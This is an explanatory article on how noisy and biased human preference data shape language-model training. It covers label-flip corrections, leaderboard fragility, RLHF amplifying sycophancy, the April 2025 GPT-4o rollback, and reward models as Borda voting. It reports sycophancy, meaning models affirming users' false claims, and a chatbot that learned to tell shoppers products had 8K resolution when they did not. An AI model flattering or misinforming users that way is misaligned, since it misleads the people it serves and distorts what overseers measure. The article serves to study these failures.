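Noise is a problem even where an answer key exists. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes tests in which some entries in the answer key were wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong entries rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%, and the researchers found no safe level of noise. However, someone with a doubtful answer key can check and correct it, which the developer of a preference dataset cannot do.

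### Can the training formula correct for noise?

If a developer knows the flip rate, the simplest correction is to build it into the model of the votes:

$$P(\text{recorded vote for } A) = (1-2e)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + e.$$

Fitting this formula to a recorded share of 74% with $e$ = 0.2 recovers the original 90% and the gap of 2.20. Wang and colleagues propose an equivalent loss, which also reduces the influence of surprising votes. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, if the model gives A a 99% chance, a vote for B pushes the gap by 0.03 instead of 0.99.

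The correction doesn't distinguish mistaken votes from a minority's honest ones. Suppose 70% of people really prefer the short necklace answer and nobody misclicks. A developer who assumes that 20% of votes are flipped would conclude that 83% prefer it and estimate a gap of 1.61 instead of 0.85. If the developer assumed 30%, they would conclude that everyone prefers it, and the estimated gap would grow without limit.

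Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that everyone would choose the same answer if nobody made errors. Under that assumption, they prove that setting the flip rate too high does no harm. The assumption is reasonable for a question such as which answer contains the correct date, but for the necklace answers it treats the preference of the 30% who like detail as an error.

Nishimori and colleagues take another route, which doesn't require the flip rate. They use a loss $\ell$ for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same constant $K$. If a share $e$ of votes flip, the average loss on a pair becomes

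$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK.$$

The noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same scores remain the best fit. However, a loss with this property recovers only the order of the answers. It favours making the gap between two answers' scores as large as possible, whether raters split 70:30 or 99:1.

The two teams tested some of the same methods, with the following win rates on HH for the Llama models.

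| Method | Treatment of votes | Nishimori and colleagues, no flips / 40% | Wang and colleagues, no flips / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Takes each vote as recorded | 84.5 / 79.6 | 85.4 / 69.8 |
| cDPO | Treats each vote as slightly uncertain | 84.3 / 79.7 | 85.3 / 70.9 |
| rDPO | Reweights votes using an assumed flip rate | 84.4 / 79.7 | 88.0 / 84.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | Recovers only the order | 85.8 / 82.1 | Not tested |
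| UDPO | Builds an assumed flip rate into the vote model | Not tested | 90.8 / 85.6 |

The results for rDPO are hard to reconcile. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the exact flip rate, but at 40% flips it beat DPO by only 0.1 points. In the other experiment, it beat DPO by 14.6 points. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports an intermediate result, with DPO among the most sensitive methods and cDPO and rDPO moderately resilient.

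Some of the gains may have little to do with correcting errors. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, rDPO's win rate was slightly higher with 20% of the labels flipped (89.3%) than with none flipped (88.0%). The win rate of IPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't model label errors, rose from 85.6% to 89.3%. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few points could come from chance or from the tuning of each method. IPO also kept a win rate of 80.0% with 40% of the labels flipped, perhaps because it is less prone than DPO to keep widening the gap between the two responses in each training pair.

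The corrections also require more knowledge of the errors than developers usually have. Nishimori and colleagues assume unlimited data and an equal chance of a flipped vote on every pair, though they acknowledge that raters probably make more mistakes when the answers are similar. *When Human Preferences Flip* lets the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, such as length. This is more realistic, but a preference for short answers and a tendency to misjudge long ones can produce the same votes, so the method needs some other way to tell them apart.

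### How noisy are real preference datasets?

Published estimates of the noise rate in preference datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate it at 39% for HH and 48% for SHP, a Stanford dataset based on Reddit votes. Their estimates for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, in which each answer has its own score, are 3.6% and 6.1%.

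The two high figures can't be rates of random flips. If 48% of SHP's labels were random errors, even a model that always identified the truly preferred answer would match only 52% of the labels. Yet Gao and colleagues list earlier results that include a reward model matching about 74% of them. For HH, the maximum would be 61%, but the list includes AI judges that matched 70% to 72%. A model could exceed these limits if it shared a pattern in the raters' errors, but those errors would then be rating bias rather than random noise.

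The estimation method probably explains the high figures. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that look wrong. They don't describe any human check. They count 321,600 samples in HH, about twice its 161,000 training pairs, which suggests that they split the pairs and labelled each answer separately as good or bad. If so, many flags would not reflect mistakes. A mediocre answer would be labelled good when paired with a terrible one and bad when paired with an excellent one. Treating these relative judgements as absolute makes correct votes look contradictory.

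Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore. The method reduced errors on HelpSteer after they flipped 20% of the labels themselves. Under the same rule, it would ignore the 39% of HH labels that fit worst with the labels of similar answers. Some of those labels would be misclicks, and others would come from people with unusual tastes.

Other noise rates come from comparing one set of judgements with another. Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the truth, such as an expert's preference, and list rates between about 15% and 41%. The rate for crowd workers on a test called MT-Bench is 19% to 37%. But AI judges on HH are compared with human votes that Pan and colleagues consider 39% noisy.

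Wang and colleagues state that 20% to 40% of real preference pairs are noisy, citing the review by Gao and colleagues, and attribute the noise to ignorance, carelessness and social bias. Honest differences in taste could produce rates just as high, since a sincere 70:30 split puts 30% of votes at odds with the majority. Disagreement with a reference measures errors only where a ground truth exists and the reference is correct.

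Retests give a more direct estimate of random flips. When people judged pairs of ChatGPT answers twice, their two judgements matched 68% of the time, which would correspond to a flip rate of 20%. This estimate is rough because it comes from 75 comparisons and counts every change of mind as an error.

If HH has a similar flip rate, the experiments above started from data that were already noisy. Flipping 40% of the labels would then leave 44% of them wrong, since flipping a wrong label makes it right. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding noise to noisy data, but they can't show how much better a model trained on noiseless votes would be.

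### Choosing the best model by luck

Noise also affects which finished model a developer keeps. Suppose ten versions of a model, called checkpoints, are all exactly as good as the current model, and each is compared with it in 400 votes. The measured win rates will scatter around 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 54% on average. About one time in five, at least one checkpoint will exceed 55%.

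If the ten checkpoints are equally good, picking the one with the highest score does no harm, though the developer will report an improvement that doesn't exist. If one has a true win rate of 52% and the other nine are at 50%, it will come first only about 28% of the time. With 1,600 votes each, the highest measured win rate among ten equal checkpoints would average about 52%. Testing the winner again on new votes takes fewer votes and gives an unbiased score, because its earlier luck won't carry over.

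In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues entered the same model on Arena twice under different names (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so chance could easily explain the difference. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap probably reflects both chance and a real difference between the versions.

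Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were all as good as the same opponent and each received 400 votes against it, the best would show a win rate of about 55% by chance. Real versions differ in quality, so testing many of them can also find a better model, but the best score will still overstate that model's quality. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the scores of every version a company submits.

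### How few votes can change a leaderboard?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of 57,477 votes from an Arena dataset swapped the top two models. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. On MT-Bench, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

The study estimated how much the gap between two models would change without each vote, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two votes whose removal did change it were both losses by one of the top models, against opponents ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results like these affect the scores most.

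The finding mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also compared only six models, and the gap between first and second place may have been larger. Huang and colleagues also applied the same test to almost 110,000 NBA games and could change the top team by removing 17 of them (0.015%). Basketball results have a ground truth, so a ranking can be this fragile even when the records contain no errors.

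Random votes can do more than make a close ranking uncertain. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. This is compatible with the result that random flips preserve order, because that result applies to models that voters compare directly.

Suppose model X has faced only a weak model and beats it 90% of the time, which puts X 2.20 above the weak model in log-odds. Model Y has faced only a medium model and beats it 73% of the time, and the medium model beats the weak one 75% of the time. Those two gaps add up to 2.09, so Y ranks just behind X. If 20% of all votes flip, X's lead over the weak model shrinks to 1.05. Y's two smaller gaps shrink less and add up to 1.19, so Y overtakes X, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not reverse this. The risk is lower when models share many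 opponents. Retiring older models can remove those shared opponents, and Singh and colleagues found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models.

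## When does a small bias in ratings grow during training?

When raters compare two answers directly, random flips in their choices shrink the gap between the answers' scores but don't change which one scores higher. A consistent bias raises the score of one kind of answer across many prompts, so training pushes the model towards that kind of answer.

Suppose a user writes that silver never tarnishes and asks whether a silver necklace would make a good gift. An agreeable answer accepts the claim, while a corrective answer points out that silver does tarnish. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it is more pleasant to read. Before preference training, the model gives each kind of answer half the time.

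### How 55% becomes 88%

A 55:45 split puts the agreeable answer's Bradley-Terry score 0.20 above the corrective answer's. The RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises movement away from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}.$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight, $e^{r/\tau}$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the average weight of the starting model's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal, so $1/\tau$ measures optimisation strength.

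At strength 1, the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of 1.22, and the trained model gives one 55% of the time, which matches the votes. At strength 5, the factor is 2.73 and the share of agreeable answers is 73%. At strength 10, the factor is 7.44 and the share is 88%, although the raters' slight preference has not changed.

Silver does tarnish, so each of these increases makes the model less accurate. The 88% figure also misrepresents the raters' tastes, because 45% of the votes went to the correction. A developer who only wanted to reflect those tastes might accept 55%.

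Random flips in the votes weaken the bias towards agreeable answers but do not remove it. If 20% of votes flip, the agreeable answer's share falls to 53%, and training at optimisation strength 10 produces 77% agreeable answers instead of 88%. A developer who raised the optimisation strength to compensate for the noise would also strengthen the bias again.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training.

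| Agreeable answers before training | After, at strength 1 | At strength 5 | At strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

### The general condition

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes how often the model shows that behaviour by

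$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\tau}\right)}{Z(x)}.$$

The behaviour grows exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentially weighted score across the starting model's answers. If a share $p$ of those answers show the behaviour, the covariance is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ is the average weight of the answers that show it and $m_0$ is the average weight of the rest. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives the change in the behaviour's share. In the silver example at strength 10, $p$ is 0.5, $m_1$ is 7.44, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 4.22, so the share rises by 0.25 × 6.44 / 4.22 = 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

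The bias does not grow if agreeable and corrective answers have the same average weight. If the corrective answers have the higher average weight, training makes the model less agreeable. The bias also does not grow if the starting model always agrees or never does, because $p(1-p)$ is then zero. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident enough in its own knowledge to ignore the user's view would be close to this case.

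When optimisation is weak, training shifts the model towards whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. Strong optimisation gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the shift. Suppose every agreeable answer scores 1, while 90% of corrective answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 3. A model that starts out agreeing 50% of the time would agree 55% of the time at optimisation strength 0.5, but only 15% of the time at strength 2. If the few highest-scoring answers were flattering instead, strong optimisation could make the model agree more often.

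The formula describes ideal training, which real training only approximates because the model has limited capacity and developers stop after a finite number of steps.

### How the raters' tilt enters the score

The scores come from votes, and Shapira and colleagues find that only votes comparing an agreeable answer with a corrective one can create a gap between the two groups. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters and there are enough votes, the gap between the groups' average scores equals the average log-odds of preferring the agreeable answer in those comparisons.

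That average can favour one kind of answer even when most votes favour the other. Suppose 90% of agreeable answers are mildly flattering and beat the correction in 60% of votes, while the other 10% are so gushing that they win only 1%. Agreeable answers win 54% of the votes overall, yet their average score is 0.09 below the correction's. Very weak optimisation would therefore make the model very slightly less agreeable. At strength 5, the gushing answers would almost disappear, but mildly flattering ones would become so common that the model agreed 87% of the time.

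Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also favour it because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on Arena or in ChatGPT. If so, hiring separate raters would reduce the bias, but the researchers haven't tested this.

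### Choosing the best of N answers

A developer can also apply optimisation without updating the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Here a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour is

$$N \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right),$$

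where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of the scores matters. If every agreeable answer scored even slightly above every corrective one, best-of-N would return a correction only when all $N$ answers were corrections. A model that starts at 50% would then agree 75% of the time with two answers to choose from and 94% of the time with four.

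Real answers also differ in other ways, which slows this down. If scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the agreeable group's average is 0.2 higher, the selected answer is agreeable 53% of the time with two candidates, about 59% with 16 and about 62% with 100.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a wrong guess from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

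They then applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. A larger $N$ made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The gap in scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, but this was a fairly easy test because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The researchers also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from. Other developers had trained that model, so this result is weaker evidence for the formula.

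The 30–40% figure doesn't measure how biased human raters are. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging style of the agreeing answers. Agreement was also harmless in at least one prompt, where the user asked the model for its favourite colour and guessed blue.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

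$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \tau \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the silver example, the penalty is 0.20 at any strength. It cancels the tilt, so the model agrees half the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. But if the model was too agreeable before training, it will still be too agreeable afterwards.

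They derived the penalty but did not test it, though they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. To use the penalty, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which users are wrong. For a question of taste, such as whether gold or silver makes the better gift, the developer would first have to decide how much agreement is too much.

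### Do human raters favour agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for the bias in human votes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used an AI grader to measure how far each answer in HH, Arena and Community Alignment validated a claim made by the user. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

| | HH | Arena | Community Alignment |
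|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, true factual claims (points) | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH and Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, so a 55:45 split is realistic. But much of this preference isn't a bias, because people should prefer agreement when the user is right. It probably is a bias when the user makes an invalid moral claim, and on those claims the datasets differ sharply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even well-founded votes for agreement could teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded.

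They didn't train any models on these votes, but they did train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from an AI judge. The judge used pairs of grading rubrics, in which one rubric emphasised a value such as supportiveness and the other suppressed it. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training with the rubrics that emphasised a value produced more inappropriate agreement than training with those that suppressed it, and the gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

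This is direct evidence that a bias in the scores has a larger effect as training continues. The effect was small, however, even though the researchers had picked 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, some gaps were positive and others negative.

Training can exaggerate other traits too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which models wrote longer answers, with more bold text and more paragraphs, after DPO on labels from an ordinary reward model.

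### Is preference training the main cause of sycophancy?

If preference training were the main cause, models should become clearly more sycophantic during that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The table compares the scores after fine-tuning on example answers with those after preference training.

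| Measure of sycophancy | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy increased in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and the average change across all nine was close to zero. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from a later stage of training with verifiable rewards.

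These results count against the idea that preference training usually creates sycophancy, but they are consistent with the formula of Shapira and colleagues, which allows a behaviour to grow, shrink or stay the same. Part of the explanation may be that the models already agreed so often that there was little room for an increase. Human preferences could also have influenced the models earlier, through the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues note that much of this data came from large commercial models that had already been through preference training.

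*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a different origin by testing models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, but they mostly kept their answer when the user only objected to it. Every model with further training gave in to objections more often than the model it was built from.

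Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, one of the same text-prediction models, and found that it abandoned correct answers 59% of the time. They used longer challenges, some with justifications and citations, and let the model answer freely, so the two studies may have measured different things.

The rate at which a model changes its answer can also be a misleading measure of how much users' claims influence it. Yao and colleagues point out that a model switches to the user's answer only if the user's claim has a larger effect than the lead its own answer has over the user's. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 in log-odds and the user's claim reduces that lead by 3, so the model switches. If training raises the lead to 4 and the claim's effect to 3.5, the model keeps its answer, although the claim now influences it more.

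### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The most detailed account is its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

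Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version and finished about 24 hours later.

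OpenAI therefore used user approval to help train the update and then to help evaluate it. The company says its user tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the feedback favoured agreement, the tests probably did too.

In the silver example, suppose users compare a new model that agrees 88% of the time with the old one, which agrees 50% of the time. They prefer agreement 55:45 when the answers differ and choose at random when they don't. The new model would win about 52% of the votes. With 10,000 votes, that is nearly four standard errors above 50%, so the comparison would show a clear improvement. A test of whether the model corrects false claims would show that it had become much worse.

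OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish the weight of the feedback reward or compare versions trained with and without that reward. It also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, which wouldn't require any change in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models.

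In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its May post, it also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over the model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. OpenAI did not suggest in either post that users' standards had changed, and a steady preference for agreeable answers would be enough to explain what it described.

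### What happens over many rounds?

Developers often update a model repeatedly, so a bias too small to notice in one update could build up. As a simplification, suppose the errors from each round of training add together. If the errors are independent and have a typical size of 1, they partly cancel, and their total after 16 rounds is typically about 4, the square root of 16. A constant bias of 1 per round doesn't cancel, so it reaches 16.

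Even a bias much smaller than the random errors in each round eventually exceeds their accumulated effect. A bias of 0.1 per round adds up to 1.6 after 16 rounds, while the random errors add up to about 4. After 100 rounds both total about 10, and after 400 the bias has reached 40 and the random errors about 20.

In the silver example, each round at strength 1 multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.22. If every round starts from the latest model and penalises only movement away from that model, ten rounds at strength 1 have the same effect as one round at strength 10, and the model agrees 88% of the time. If every round restarts from the original model instead, the model agrees 55% of the time, however many rounds there are.

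Other things besides restarting can break the pattern. Raters who like a little flattery may dislike a lot of it, so the bias could shrink or reverse as the model becomes more agreeable. A developer might notice the trend and correct it. In any case, growth slows as the model approaches 100%.

### Experiments with repeated training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and then trained them for several rounds. In their DPO experiments, the latest model's answer always counted as better than the original model's. The trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. In the one setup where it did grow after restarting, it stopped growing after the second round.

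These results match the simple calculation. However, the simulation applied the preference every time, while people might prefer the trait only 55% of the time and would probably stop preferring it before it became extreme. Roe and colleagues also found that traits rarely grew when models only imitated the previous model's answers, so a trait seems to build up only when a preference repeatedly favours it.

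Repeated rounds of RLHF can also reduce a reward model's errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round, this simulated rater compared answers from the latest model, and the researchers trained a new reward model on data that included these comparisons. Over the rounds, the reward model's scores moved closer to the simulated rater's, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Even after the fourth, training still slightly exploited the reward model's remaining errors.

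Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they pooled the votes from all rounds and restarted the language model from the same point each time. When they continued from the latest model instead, it couldn't recover from the damage done in earlier rounds. New votes reduced the reward model's mistakes about what the simulated rater liked, but they couldn't have corrected a bias in the rater itself, because the researchers treated its verdicts as the truth.

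Pooling votes is also safer when raters' standards stay the same. Suppose people give an older model's answers an average score of 3.4 in January. By December their standards have risen, and they give a newer model's equally good answers an average of 2.9. A reward model trained on both sets would learn to score the older style half a point higher, although nobody prefers it. Evaluation drift can create a rating bias this way. Having people compare both styles directly in the same month would avoid it.

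Neither experiment tested whether drifting human standards cause a trait to build up, because both used simulated preferences that followed the same rule in every round. Roe and colleagues mention Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that people's preferences may drift towards the habits of the models they use, which could reinforce a trait from one round to the next. But Roe and colleagues' experiments don't include such a change, and the Arena study that found rising standards didn't train any models. To show this effect, researchers would have to train successive models on votes from real people and compare them with models trained on votes from people whose standards had stayed the same.

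## What does "measure what matters" require when raters value different things?

Even if raters' standards never changed, developers would still have to decide what the ratings are for. Measuring what matters requires three decisions that collecting more data doesn't settle: which construct to measure, whose judgement counts, and how to combine judgements that conflict.

Suppose a company asks 100 students which of two answers is more helpful, and 80 pick the first. If it asked 10,000, it would know almost exactly how similar students respond to the word "helpful". It still wouldn't know what they took the word to mean, whether it should have asked other students, or whether 80% support is a good enough reason to train on the first answer.

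### Which construct?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests of language models, from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark defined and measured its construct. Most of the papers (78.2%) gave a definition, but the experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the construct, such as harmlessness, has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures are themselves based on the experts' ratings, and when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52.

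Human ratings contributed to the scores in only 13.0% of the benchmarks, and most of the others had an answer key. A contested definition does more harm without a key, because each rater applies their own. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what the construct includes and excludes, and measuring its components separately. For helpfulness, a developer might collect separate scores for accuracy and tone.

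Separate scores make the disagreement easier to see, but someone still has to decide how much each score counts. If one answer scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and another scores 3 and 5, the second has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If accuracy counts three times as much as tone, the first has the higher average, 4.25 against 3.5. Collecting more ratings of accuracy or tone would not show which weighting is right.

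Statistics can reveal that a rating measures the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Different measures of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and those correlations should distinguish the construct from others (discriminant validity). If helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.8 with answer length and only 0.2 with whether users finished their task, a developer should suspect that the raters were rewarding length. But immediate satisfaction and task success could both pass these checks, and a developer would still have to choose between them.

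### Whose judgement?

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This makes it slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the grant.

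Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and gain 1 unit of benefit from the other content but nothing from the grant information. The remaining 20% have low incomes and gain 10 units from the grant information but nothing from the other content. If everyone votes for what benefits them, the other content wins with 80% of the vote. But its average benefit across all users is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units, while the grant information's is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units.

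The company could have polled everyone applying to college instead of its own customers. If 55% of applicants had low incomes, the grant information would win 55:45. Changes in the rater pool can look like drift, but here the company has to decide which pool is right, and it can't settle that by collecting more votes from its customers. The choice matters less if the company cares about average benefit, which favours the grant information as long as more than one student in eleven has a low income. When the share is between 9% and 50%, the majority vote and average benefit favour different answers.

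### The same person, before and after

People may also disagree with their own earlier ratings once they see the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot that learned from immediate ratings with one that learned from ratings given in hindsight. Both advised customers of an online shop and could see every product feature, while customers had to ask about the features.

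The researchers trained both chatbots from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using DPO. A larger Llama model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. For one chatbot, the simulated customer judged the conversations before learning how the purchase turned out. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

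The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each a requirement for a product. Participants talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
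| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. In a related experiment with a smaller model, satisfaction rose during training on immediate feedback while actual benefit fell. The model learned to tell customers that products had 8K resolution when they didn't.

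Hindsight was the better guide here because each product either met the requirement or didn't, and the second rating took that fact into account. It's less clear which rating to trust when there is no such fact. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to leave a job might be relieved after a week, regret it after a year and be glad of it after five, so developers who use hindsight have to decide how long to wait. Sound advice can also turn out badly through bad luck, and people may talk themselves into liking whatever they chose. Liang and colleagues trained on simulated customers and used pre-written replies in the test with people, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people's hindsight would work as training data.

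### The voting rule inside a reward model

Once a developer has chosen which raters to ask and when, a standard reward model combines the raters' judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as a student's income, the rater's identity or the way the rater reads "helpful". They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to votes with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins.

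The proof is short. Let $r_y$ be the score of answer $y$, let $z$ be a randomly chosen answer to compare it with, and let $\sigma$ be the Bradley-Terry formula. Training stops adjusting $r_y$ when the model predicts as many wins for $y$ as it has in the votes:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sigma(r_y - r_z)\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[P(y \text{ beats } z)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with $r_y$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

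With two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. In the college example, the other content scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above the grant information. With three or more answers, the two rules can disagree. Suppose raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer to the necklace question. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them medium, long, short.

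| Answer | Votes against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the short one. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer the medium answer to the short one, when only 40% do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, explains that the Borda count favours compromises that few people strongly object to. Its critics complain that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

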